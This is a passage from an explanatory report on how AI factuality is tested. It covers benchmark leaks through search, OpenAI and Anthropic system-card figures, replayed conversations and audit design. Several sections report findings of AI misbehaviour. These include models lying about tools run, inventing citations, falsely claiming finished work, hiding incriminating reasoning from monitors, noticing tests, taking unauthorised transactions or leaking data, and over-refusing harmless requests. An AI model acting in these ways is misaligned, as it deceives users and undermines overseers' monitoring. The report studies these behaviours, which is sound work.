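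These questions might just have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the copies had raised the overall score by about half a point (3.4% × 15). That could decide a close ranking but would hardly change anyone's view of a product. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's systems almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, so the size of the problem also depends on the search tool.

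Blocking one site doesn't stop leaks from others. Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages older than the test, which lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. But the drop doesn't measure how much leaked answers had raised the scores, because a date filter also removes useful new pages, and this one could miss pages with no recorded date.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an openly available system that searches repeatedly before it answers, on medical exam questions, which many websites copy. On one older set, MedMCQA, the system found a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. Its overall score was 72.5% without search and 87.3% with search.

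In the detailed counts, the system got about 95% of the leaked questions right and 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally difficult, leaks account for about 2.5 of the 15 points gained, and ordinary searching accounts for most of the rest.

Wang and colleagues put the largest score inflation at 4%, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This looks too high, because they detected a leaked answer for only three of those questions, which could add at most two points. The 4% matches the difference between the overall score and the score on questions whose search results contained no suspicious link, but a suspicious link may not contain an answer.

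A high leak rate can also have little effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam. But it scored 97% with search off and 99% with search on, so the leaks could not have raised its score much.

A search tool is meant to find correct answers online, so finding one isn't always a leak. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports web searches for 513 questions from MMLU, an older set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The results contained the correct answer for 25.3% of the questions, but only 13.8% met the stricter test for contamination, which also required a substantial part of the question's wording. The stricter figure is more relevant here, though it doesn't count reworded copies.

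How a tester corrects for a leak affects the score. Anthropic corrected two of Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp results in March 2026. For the best single-agent result, it marked three questions wrong because the model had reached the answers by an unintended route, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a multi-agent system, it found 11 such answers, blocked the leaks and reran the questions, and the system still got eight right. Rerunning the questions is the better method because marking a leaked question wrong assumes that the model couldn't have answered it without the leak.

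A system's searches during one test run can also leave clues online for the next. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an Anthropic finding that some commercial websites turn search queries into permanent public pages.

### The GPT-6 Astra card

Developers control far more of these conditions than outsiders do, but they also struggle to keep results comparable. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch. OpenAI also says that graders, datasets and policies change, so readers generally shouldn't compare its new safety scores with those in older cards.

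Comparing Astra with the latest version of GPT-5.6 Sol is a sensible way to find out whether Astra is better than the model it replaces, but it can't show how Sol has changed since its release. To measure that, OpenAI would have to run Sol's launch and current versions on the same test.

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, because the earlier runs were misconfigured. A copy of the launch post from 5 September gives Astra 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, and the corrected card gives 64.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol has 60.5% in both. Correcting the test setup therefore widened Astra's lead from 2.9 to 4.2 points.

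Anyone who compared the first figure with a run in October could have mistaken the correction for an improvement in the model. OpenAI doesn't say in the card which setting was wrong, so other teams can't check whether they have made the same mistake.

### Fixing the model and the pages

The simplest way to keep the model the same between tests is to use a dated version. Han and colleagues, for example, name the judge for their SimpleQA runs as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, so a later team knows which model to request. But developers retire old versions, and consumer products rarely let users choose one by date. A dated version also fixes only the model's weights, so the search index can still change.

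A frozen collection keeps the index and the pages the same when a test is repeated. To build BrowseComp-Plus, Chen, Ma and their team gave o3 the questions and answers from BrowseComp and told it to find pages that supported each answer. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the evidence, or about half an hour for each of the 830 questions that were kept. The researchers also added misleading pages from related searches, which brought the collection to 100,195 documents.

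This process dropped 436 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. Chen and colleagues lost 124 because o3 supplied no usable evidence and 137 because at least one page couldn't be downloaded, in some cases because o3 had invented the address. The other 175 failed the human check. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, attributes the losses to expired links and inaccessible pages, which explain only some of them.

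*UniACE* used agents based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 to find new pages for the missing questions. This restores much of the original test, but it may favour those two models because they have already found the pages.

Archived pages are useful for questions about the past, because an archive from before a given date can't contain later news. But an archive holds only what someone saved. *TimeWarp* (2026), which rebuilt old versions of websites, found no individual Wikipedia pages from 2001 in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine and had to reconstruct the layout.

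*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a compromise between searching an archive and searching the live web. If a model requests ten results, five come from the archive. The search tool takes the top five pages from the live web and removes any that fail a check for later information, without replacing them. This reaches more sources than the archive alone, but the live results can still change between runs, and the check can miss later information.

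All these methods make runs more comparable by removing part of the product. If a company's live search gets worse, the score on a frozen collection will stay the same, and a new model might do better on the collection while users get worse answers. The tester therefore still has to test the live product, and can use the frozen run to help tell whether the model caused a change.

### Logs and repeated runs

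Full logs cost less than a frozen collection and help with both kinds of test. *VistaHop* records the search provider, the time, the queries, the ranked results and the rules for reusing saved results. Also saving the text of each page lets another team check the answer after the page changes.

Testers can also use logs to look for leaks after a test. *Agent2World* (2025) compared everything that a search agent had retrieved with the reference solutions and found no shared run of ten words or symbols in 50 tasks. This check takes little effort, but it would miss a paraphrased solution.

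The main obstacle is again access, since commercial research products don't return the full search history, as Wang and colleagues point out. Publishing logs also creates a risk, because a search tool can find a public file of questions and answers. Restricting access to registered researchers reduces this risk but means fewer people can check the results.

Repeated runs help average out random variation in the model's answers, but five runs cost about five times as much as one and don't replace a larger set of questions. Asking 200 questions five times gives a precise result for those 200, which may not be typical of what users ask.

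### How many questions are enough?

In the opening example, the tester wants to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 8%. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size. Statisticians call these the significance level and the power. If each run uses a different random set of questions, the number needed in each is about

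n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.08, the result is 7.84 × 0.1211 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,055 questions per run. A slightly more exact formula gives about 1,060. An audit with 30 answers per product, like NewsGuard's, can detect only much larger changes.

Using the same questions in both runs can reduce this number. If a question is wrong both times, or right both times, it doesn't affect the difference. Let D be the share of questions whose result changes in either direction, and d the rise in the error rate, here 0.03. The number of questions is then about

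n = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²)]² ÷ d².

| Share of March errors that recur in October | Newly wrong | Newly right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (the runs are unrelated) | 7.6% | 4.6% | About 1,060 |
| 60% | 5% | 2% | About 610 |
| 80% | 4% | 1% | About 430 |
| 100% | 3% | 0% | About 260 |

The middle columns are shares of all questions. Pairing helps a lot if the system tends to fail on the same questions each time, and not at all if its errors are unrelated. A small pilot with two runs can show which case is closer to the truth. But paired questions are more likely to leak or have their failures patched, so a tester should keep them private and add some new ones each time.

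The calculation assumes one mark per question. Ten claims from the same answer contain less information than ten claims from separate answers, because errors tend to cluster. If the correlation between claims in an answer is 0.1, a tester with unpaired runs needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many claims, or about 2,000 claims from 200 answers in each run.

### Finding out what moved

With enough questions, the tester can be fairly confident that the error rate rose, but still won't know why. Control runs can narrow down the cause.

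| Control run | What a different result points to |
|---|---|
| The October judge marks the saved March answers | The judge, or the pages it finds |
| The model answers the March questions with search off | The weights, instructions or settings |
| The model answers with the same frozen collection | The same, including how it searches and uses documents |
| The search tool receives the saved March queries | The index, the ranking or the pages |

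Suppose the March judge found errors in 5% of the March answers, and the October judge finds errors in 7% of them. The answers are identical, so two points of the three-point rise come from the marking. The October judge may be better at finding errors, or it may have counted answers as wrong because the pages they cite have disappeared since March.

Changing judges can easily shift results by this much. Fan and colleagues checked their judge against human verdicts on a set of claims. On the same claims, OpenAI's web-search judge matched the human verdicts three percentage points less often than theirs on whether a source supported the claim, and one point more often on whether the source existed. The tester should therefore use one judge for both sets of answers, and give it the saved pages instead of letting it search again.

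Control questions serve a similar purpose within a run. A tester can include settled facts that need no search, facts that changed recently, and questions with false premises. If only the answers about recent facts get worse, the search tool is a likely cause. The correct answers to the controls need to be balanced, such as between yes and no. Otherwise, as the prime numbers showed, a change in the model's default answer could look like a change in its knowledge. Outsiders can usually run the judge control and these questions, but only the developer can run all the controls on a finished product.

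### A minimum record

Another team would need at least the following to repeat a test and interpret a different result:

- the exact questions, their order within each conversation, and the reference answers with their sources and the date on which each was correct
- the product or model name, the dated version if there is one, the account type, the reasoning level and the sampling settings
- the system prompt and the list of tools, or a statement that the company doesn't disclose them
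- the time, place and language of each request
- the search provider, any blocked sites or date limits, and for each search the query, the ranked results and the text that the model received
- every full answer with its citations, including refusals and failed requests (one of Han and colleagues' runs lost 121 of 2,500 questions to technical failures)
- the judge's dated version, instructions, settings, searches and individual marks, with the results of any human check
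- the number of runs per question and the rule for combining them
- every later correction, with the old value, the new value and the setting that was wrong

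## What developers' model and system cards report

A developer has the logs, the dated weights and the system prompt, so its system card could contain most of the information another team would need. OpenAI's cards contain much less than that on hallucination. The company also changed its tests several times between August 2025 and September 2026, so figures from different cards may not be comparable.

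### From public questions to ChatGPT conversations

The GPT-5 card of August 2025 reports tests on three public question sets (SimpleQA, LongFact and FActScore) and on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI also published the instructions it gave the judge for LongFact and FActScore. An outside team could therefore repeat much of this work, but not the test on ChatGPT conversations, which are private.

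The same card covers questions that lack the information needed to answer them. OpenAI took a set of questions about charts, removed the charts, and counted how often a model answered as if it had seen them. Its older model o3 gave these deceptive responses 87% of the time, against 9% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking to admit when an image was missing, so the 9% may partly reflect practice on similar tasks. The model did less well on AbstentionBench, a public set that includes unanswerable questions, where it recognised 53% of the cases in which it should have declined, against 44% for o3.

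The hallucination section of OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which covers GPT-5.2, no longer includes public questions and uses only prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 Thinking was about as accurate as its predecessors, or slightly better. But in its launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, OpenAI claimed that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking.

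Both statements can be true. For example, a fall from 8% to 5.6% is a 30% reduction but a difference of only 2.4 percentage points. The tests may also have differed, since the card counts responses with a major error, while the post refers to responses with errors and specifies the highest reasoning level. Still, a customer who read only the post would have got a much more favorable impression than one who read only the card.

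OpenAI also sorted the GPT-5.2 prompts by topic and reported a hallucination rate below 1% with browsing on in five areas, including law and academic essays. Two months later, Fan and colleagues reported rates above one third in both law and research for the same model with search on. The results are compatible because OpenAI looked for factual errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts, while Fan and colleagues used obscure questions and also checked the citations. A law firm would need to know which test is closer to its own work.

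### Replaying conversations that users had flagged

In 2026, OpenAI began testing models on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. It removes identifying details, has a new model answer the same prompts, and checks the new answers. The main safety-test section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) contains no hallucination test, but OpenAI used prompts from flagged conversations in its launch claims for that model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses 18% less likely to contain any error.

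The test first appeared in these cards in April, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, while its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The 23% figure is ambiguous. It could also mean that claims were 23% less likely to be wrong, which is the kind of comparison OpenAI made in its statement about GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 got 70% of its claims right, GPT-5.5 would get 86% right on the first reading and 77% on the second.

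OpenAI says GPT-5.5's claims are 23% less likely to be false than GPT-5.4's, but its responses are only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it tends to make more claims per response. This is arithmetically possible. Suppose GPT-5.4 makes ten claims per response, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, so that 65% of its responses contain an error. If that chance falls by 23%, to 7.7%, a model that makes about 12.5 claims per response will have an error in 63% of them, which is 3% fewer. The second model would give more correct information per response, but nearly as many false claims.

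This is probably the internal test that the OpenAI commenter on Hacker News cited in defence of GPT-5.5. The commenter claimed a substantial improvement, which fairly describes the 23% but not the 3%.

Three more cards followed before Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for the faster model that handled everyday chats, adds two sets of prompts to the flagged ones, one representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts and the other made up of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, returns to flagged conversations alone and describes two measures, how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user had flagged. It drops the share of wrong claims, the measure on which GPT-5.5 had improved more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August card for updated versions of that family,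 restores all three sets of prompts and the share of wrong claims.

The table shows what OpenAI disclosed about each test.

| Model and date | Prompts | Search for the tested model | What OpenAI counts | Main comparison | Can outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | SimpleQA | Off | Questions answered wrongly | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o | Yes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | LongFact, FActScore | On and off | Wrong claims | o3, o4-mini | Largely |
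| GPT-5, August 2025 | Representative ChatGPT prompts | On | Wrong claims; responses with a major error | o3, GPT-4o | No |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Representative ChatGPT prompts | On for the result below 1% | Wrong claims; responses with a major error | Earlier GPT-5 models | No |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Flagged conversations | Not stated | Wrong claims; responses with an error | GPT-5.4 | No |
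| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Fact-heavy, flagged and high-stakes prompts | Not stated | Wrong claims; responses with an error | GPT-5.3 Instant | No |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Flagged conversations | Not stated | Responses with an error; repeats of the flagged error | GPT-5.5 | No |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Fact-heavy, flagged and high-stakes prompts | Not stated | Wrong claims; responses with an error | GPT-5.5 Instant | No |
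| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged conversations | Not stated | Responses with an error; repeats of the flagged error | GPT-5.6 Sol | No |

In none of these hallucination tests does OpenAI state whether the model had ChatGPT's own system prompt.

The size of a reported improvement depends as much on the model used for comparison as on the choice of prompts. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5. In August, it reported that a newer version of GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for quick answers. The older version stayed in use in Codex, so for a time two models with the same name had very different published improvements.

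Readers can't safely combine the reductions in wrong claims reported for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Multiplying them suggests that the share of wrong claims fell by almost half from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 (0.67 × 0.77 = 0.52, reading the 23% as a fall in errors), but this is correct only if OpenAI used the same conversations, judge and versions of each model both times. OpenAI warns that the versions may differ, and it doesn't say whether it adds newly flagged conversations between releases.

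### Was search on?

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and repeats user-flagged errors less often. It doesn't say whether Astra could search. In the earlier cards for GPT-5.5 Instant and the August update, OpenAI says that the judge had web access, but not whether the models being judged did.

OpenAI states in the GPT-5.5 card that, unless otherwise noted, its results come from evaluations in "an offline setting". In the GPT-5 card, it used "offline" for tests on a fixed set of messages, as opposed to measurements on live traffic. Such tests can include search, so the phrase does not necessarily mean that the model had no internet access.

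ChatGPT has browsing on by default, so a realistic replay of an old conversation would include it. The new model could run its own searches, but these would return today's pages for a question asked months ago, and any improvement might come from a better search index or a greater willingness to search. It could instead receive the search results saved in the original conversation, but these may have caused the original error, and any improvement would mostly reflect how the model reads documents. The model could also answer from its weights, without search.

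Reasoning level can also affect the results. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest level available in ChatGPT, because most people use something close to it. It found that Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was especially large at very low reasoning levels, so a user who always chooses the highest level can therefore expect a smaller gain.

### What flagged conversations can show

These conversations have advantages over trivia questions because people wanted the answers and asked in their own words, and because the earlier mistake was serious enough for someone to report. Replaying them can reveal that a model gives bad advice about a tenancy agreement even if it scores well on the birthdays of obscure scientists.

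But the way OpenAI selects the conversations makes the results hard to interpret. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use, and warns readers of the Astra card not to treat the results as production rates. The selection can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each give a wrong answer in 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, but share only 50 of those errors. Users of the older model flag all 100 of its errors, and the developer replays those conversations. If the older model repeats itself, it gets all 100 wrong again, while the newer one gets 50 wrong. The newer model seems to have halved the error rate, although the two are equally accurate over the full 1,000.

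In practice the distortion would be smaller, because a model doesn't always repeat its mistakes and some flagged errors come from models older than the one in the comparison. OpenAI's results suggest that the distortion doesn't guarantee a flattering figure, since responses with errors fell by only 3% for GPT-5.5. The measure of repeated errors is more vulnerable to distortion. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. A model that makes different mistakes but hardly fewer of them would produce this pattern.

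The August results are more convincing in this respect. Sol's error rates fell by roughly 60% on all three sets of prompts, including the two that OpenAI didn't build from users' complaints. If selection explained most of the improvement, error rates should have fallen more on the flagged set than on the others. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's error rates fell less evenly, by over 60% on the high-stakes prompts and roughly 30% on the other two sets.

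Users can also flag only the errors they notice. Someone who knows that Claude Shannon was born in Petoskey can report an answer that gives Gaylord, but someone who asked because they didn't know probably can't. Plausible errors on unfamiliar subjects, which are the most likely to deceive people, are therefore likely to be underrepresented among flagged errors.

### Replaying ordinary conversations

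A developer can avoid much of this selection by replaying a random sample of conversations. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and it uses the method to estimate how often a new model will break its content rules or deceive users. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI proceeded as follows:

1. It sampled past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, leaving out those with images or other media.
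2. It removed the last reply from each conversation and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one.
3. Software labelled the new replies for problems such as concealed uncertainty or false claims of finished work.
4. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5 and compared the simulated rates with those in GPT-5.5's real replies, to see how accurate the simulation was.

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. In the check on GPT-5.5, the median simulated rate was off by a factor of 1.5. This error is slightly larger than the predicted 30% fall (a factor of about 1.4) and much larger than the 10% fall (about 1.1). Comparing two simulations removes some of the error they share, so the predictions are still of some use. OpenAI accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm for each kind of behaviour and didn't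 adjust for testing several at once, so one or more of the apparent changes could easily be due to chance.

Removing personal details can create errors. When OpenAI replayed representative conversations for GPT-5.5, the estimated rate of fabricated facts rose. OpenAI suspects that its de-identification software produced false positives, which may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. For example, a judge might treat a statement about a person as invented because the software removed the text that supported it. The same problem could affect flagged conversations, which OpenAI also strips of personal details.

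Models sometimes suspect that a replay is a test. OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff and searched the models' written reasoning for signs of this suspicion. It found them in 8.83% of runs by Astra and 4.76% of runs by GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model in the same family, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI also compared the models on only the tasks where none of them had voiced suspicion. GPT-6 Sol had 37% fewer cases of serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol on those tasks, compared with 36% fewer on the full set. This check is useful, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

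Measuring deception in live traffic avoids most of these problems. In a trial with real users before the release of GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI used software to read the model's reasoning and estimated that it was deceptive 1.6% of the time. The deception included lying about which tools it had run, inventing citations, and expressing more confidence in an answer than its reasoning justified. The estimate is one of the few figures in the cards that describe ordinary use, but it misses deception that the model doesn't reveal in its reasoning. OpenAI has since found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there, so a lower rate by this method in a later card could partly reflect deception that had become harder to detect.

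### Public tests and private conversations

Outsiders can check a public test by reading the questions, finding faulty reference answers, running other companies' models and noticing when a result depends on the judge. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with the flagged conversations. In these hallucination sections, OpenAI doesn't report how many conversations it replayed, whether it confirmed that the flagged statements were false, or how often people agreed with the judge. It had reported 75% agreement for GPT-5.

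OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.5 card that it wanted to focus on cases where errors harm users. The older public questions had also become less informative, since gpt-5-thinking's error rates on LongFact and FActScore with browsing were already at or below 1%, and public answers can leak into training data and search results. These are good reasons to add a private test, but a developer can do that and still publish results that others can verify. When GPT-5.5 came out, its card included no public hallucination test that could put the disputed 86% from Artificial Analysis in context.

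Google's researchers have put more of their work on factuality into tests that others can run. SimpleQA Verified has public questions. The FACTS tests separate answers from memory, answers with a search tool and answers based on supplied documents, which makes it easier to see which ability improved. The researchers keep some FACTS questions private to limit leaks. However, they chose the questions in all these tests, and those questions may not resemble what people ask Gemini.

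A developer could combine the two approaches by running each new model on one public test, with search off and on, and also on a random sample of its users' conversations. An outside evaluator with access to that sample could check the judge's decisions without publishing anyone's messages.

In either kind of test, a model can lower its response-level rate just by writing less. OpenAI adjusts for length on its health tests, where longer answers tend to score higher, by subtracting points from long answers (1.47 points for every 500 characters over 2,000 on HealthBench Professional). It describes no such correction for hallucination. If it published the number of correct claims per response, as it did for GPT-5, readers could tell whether a model had become more accurate or was only giving shorter answers.

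### Comparing one company's card with another's

Readers can't use a percentage improvement in one company's card to rank its model against another company's. If one developer cuts its error rate from 20% to 8%, it can advertise a 60% reduction. A competitor that goes from 5% to 4% can advertise only 20%, but its model still makes half as many errors. OpenAI mostly reports its recent results as percentage improvements, always over one of its own models.

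Testing Claude or Gemini on OpenAI's flagged conversations wouldn't solve this. Users reported those conversations because an OpenAI model had got something wrong, so other companies' models would have the same advantage as the newer model in the example of 1,000 conversations.

Similar scores on similar tests can also be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.6 on SimpleQA Verified is an F-score on 1,000 selected questions, while gpt-5-thinking's 55% on SimpleQA without the web is plain accuracy on the original set. Turning search on for only one of the models would distort the comparison even more.

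The amount a company discloses is also a poor guide to how honest its models are. The commentator thezvi wrote in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's card was a light read and that Anthropic's cards contain a lot that OpenAI's lack. Anthropic's detailed account of how Claude Opus 4.5 left out search results makes that model look worse than one whose developer never looked for such behaviour. The account can't be compared with Astra's tenfold improvement on the broken-search test, because Anthropic describes particular conversations, while OpenAI gives a ratio between two of its own models.

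## Choosing what an audit should examine

An audit, unlike a system card, comes from someone independent. The auditor examines the evidence and gives an opinion on whether a claim is true, such as the claim that an assistant's medical answers are reliable. The auditor can examine the weights, the whole deployed system or something in between, and there are good arguments for each.

### The case for the weights

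An auditor can easily identify the weights it tested by publishing a hash of the file that holds them, a short code that in practice changes whenever any of the weights does. A hospital with a copy of the weights can later compute the hash of its own file and check that it is running the same model. There is no equivalent check for a product whose search index changes daily.

A single model also ends up in many products. GPT-6 Astra runs in ChatGPT and in dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI added to the Astra card on 29 September 2026. Other companies build on it as well. If the model itself gives a wrong drug dose, one audit can reveal an error that might otherwise appear in all of these products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, therefore starts "upstream", with the developer. It argues that an audit of a downstream company is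 fully credible only if someone has also audited the model or system that company builds on.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then run the models with any instructions, and the developers can't take the weights back, so an audit before publication is the last one that can change what people download.

Access to the weights also helps in testing honesty. A tester who sees only answers has to infer what a model takes to be true, while one with the weights can also examine the model's internal activity. The card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a tool that translates this activity into short descriptions. Anthropic applied it to conversations that its monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, and found cases in which the model invented facts and internally represented them as fabrications. The translations may be wrong, but they provide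 a kind of evidence that a tester can't get from answers alone.

A fixed file of model weights doesn't guarantee fixed test results. *AuditKIT* (2026), which presents a software library for testing models, includes a case study in which differences in the software running the model changed how many answers exactly matched the reference. In another case study, a different method of extracting the final answer from each reply changed the ranking of the models, although the replies were identical. An auditor of the weights therefore also has to record the software that runs the model and extracts its answers.

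The hash also identifies only the weights the developer released. People who download them can retrain them, and customers who use a model over the internet never see the file. No test of the weights can show what a search tool will return.

### The case for the deployed system

A nurse who is told the wrong dose by an assistant is harmed by the product, whichever part of it failed. Safety engineers in older industries already think this way. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that engineers assess a self-driving car for the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet, while researchers working on the safety of large language models typically study dangers that don't depend on a particular use.

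Even one line in a system prompt can affect accuracy. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, compared neutral instructions with instructions to answer briefly, using factual questions and questions based on misinformation. Asking for brevity significantly affected 11 of 17 models, and performance fell by up to 20%. A company might add such a line only to make answers fit on a phone screen, and an audit of the bare model would miss the effect.

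Users also need help checking a model's answers, such as cited sources or stated uncertainty. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 popular tests of models and found that none scored whether answers include such help. A model could do well on all 16 and still make its mistakes very hard for a pharmacist to catch.

Deployed systems are numerous and change quickly, so a result for one product may soon be out of date and is hard to compare with another's. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that comparability matters but think testers too often put it ahead of validity. They suggest testing every model inside the same few scaffolds, meaning standard sets of instructions and surrounding software. This would make comparisons fairer, but the scaffolds would still differ from the products people use.

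Companies could also reply that they already measure their products through usage data. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that clicks and completed tasks show whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether users can verify what it tells them. This argument is strong for truthfulness, because a user who believes a false answer may appear satisfied.

Cost is a more serious difficulty. *Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates that its lightest kind of audit of a leading developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A truthfulness audit of one small product should cost far less, but hundreds of companies would waste money by each paying for a deep examination of the same weights, even if the developer allowed it.

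### How much do the settings matter?

An auditor can't test the weights and then apply a fixed correction for a given instruction, because the instruction doesn't always improve results by the same amount. OpenAI's workplace tests of Sol and Astra, described earlier, show this. The table breaks the results down by type of outcome, first without the confirmation policy (the rule on asking for approval) and then with it.

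| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |

(The lower rows presumably cover only the tasks in which that outcome was possible, since some of the rates exceed the overall one.)

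The policy cut Sol's overall rate by 57% and Astra's by 12%. An auditor who assumed the policy would cut Astra's rate by the same proportion as Sol's would predict a rate of 1.4% for Astra, less than half the actual rate. The policy probably had less effect on Astra because OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, which left less for the policy to prevent.

These results support both sides. The policy more than halved Sol's rate, so a test without it would misrepresent the product. But even the best GPT-5.6 model with the policy had a rate of 5.7%, worse than Astra's without it, so the choice of weights mattered more. OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, and the tasks tested actions rather than statements, so an instruction to check sources might not reduce false statements by a similar amount.

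Anthropic reports a similar comparison for requests that Claude should refuse or redirect. The first figure in each cell is for the model without a system prompt, and the second is for claude.ai, the company's consumer product, with a nearly final version of its system prompt.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
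| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% → 98.51% | 0.01% → 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% → 98.79% | 0.35% → 0.55% |

Opus 5's unsafe responses fell from 3.66% to 1.46%, while its needless refusals rose fivefold from a very low level. Sonnet 5 moved from third place to first on harmful requests, so an auditor who ranked the bare models would have put a different model first. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the safety instructions in the prompt. However, the figures without a prompt combine runs with and without extended reasoning, and Opus 5 on claude.ai always reasons before answering, so reasoning may explain some of its improvement.

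A product can also switch models in the middle of a conversation. When safety filters flag a request to Opus 5, they can end the conversation or pass the request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic audited this system and found that it behaved slightly worse on several measures than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 is less well aligned. Anthropic still considers the full system safer, since the older model is less able to help with serious harm.

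The switch could also affect factual answers. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's accuracy on the public AA-Omniscience questions was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate was 6% higher. An auditor of the product therefore needs to know which model answers which questions.

The experiment most closely related to honesty is a small one by Vishwarupe and colleagues, who collected 180 conversations from three models in four scaffolds. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check it. A prompt that explicitly asked for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33 in every scaffold.

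An auditor can't assume that a new and better model will make the surrounding software less important. Better models sometimes depend less on their settings, as Astra did with the confirmation policy. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found mixed evidence for this pattern on questions that require an AI agent to use tools. On the harder questions, Opus depended on its scaffold more than Anthropic's smaller models did.

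### "AI safety is not a model property"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who criticised the prime-number test of GPT-4, argue more broadly in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email itself may contain only a deadline and a request to click, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write any such email would also refuse ordinary marketing work. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners.

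Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its setting, so blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is worthwhile for some content, such as sexual images of children, which is harmful however it is used.

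Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety applies only partly to truthfulness. It depends on the model not knowing the user's purpose, but "Claude Shannon was born in Gaylord" is false whatever the user's purpose. A model's accuracy on stable facts is therefore much closer to being a property of the weights than its safety is. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice from their argument, and say that studying models makes sense for understanding that kind of harm.

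Whether an answer is correct sometimes depends on context. A dose that is right for an adult may be dangerous for a child, and the correct name of the pope depends on the date. Groundedness can't be a property of the weights alone, because it describes how well a source supports an answer.

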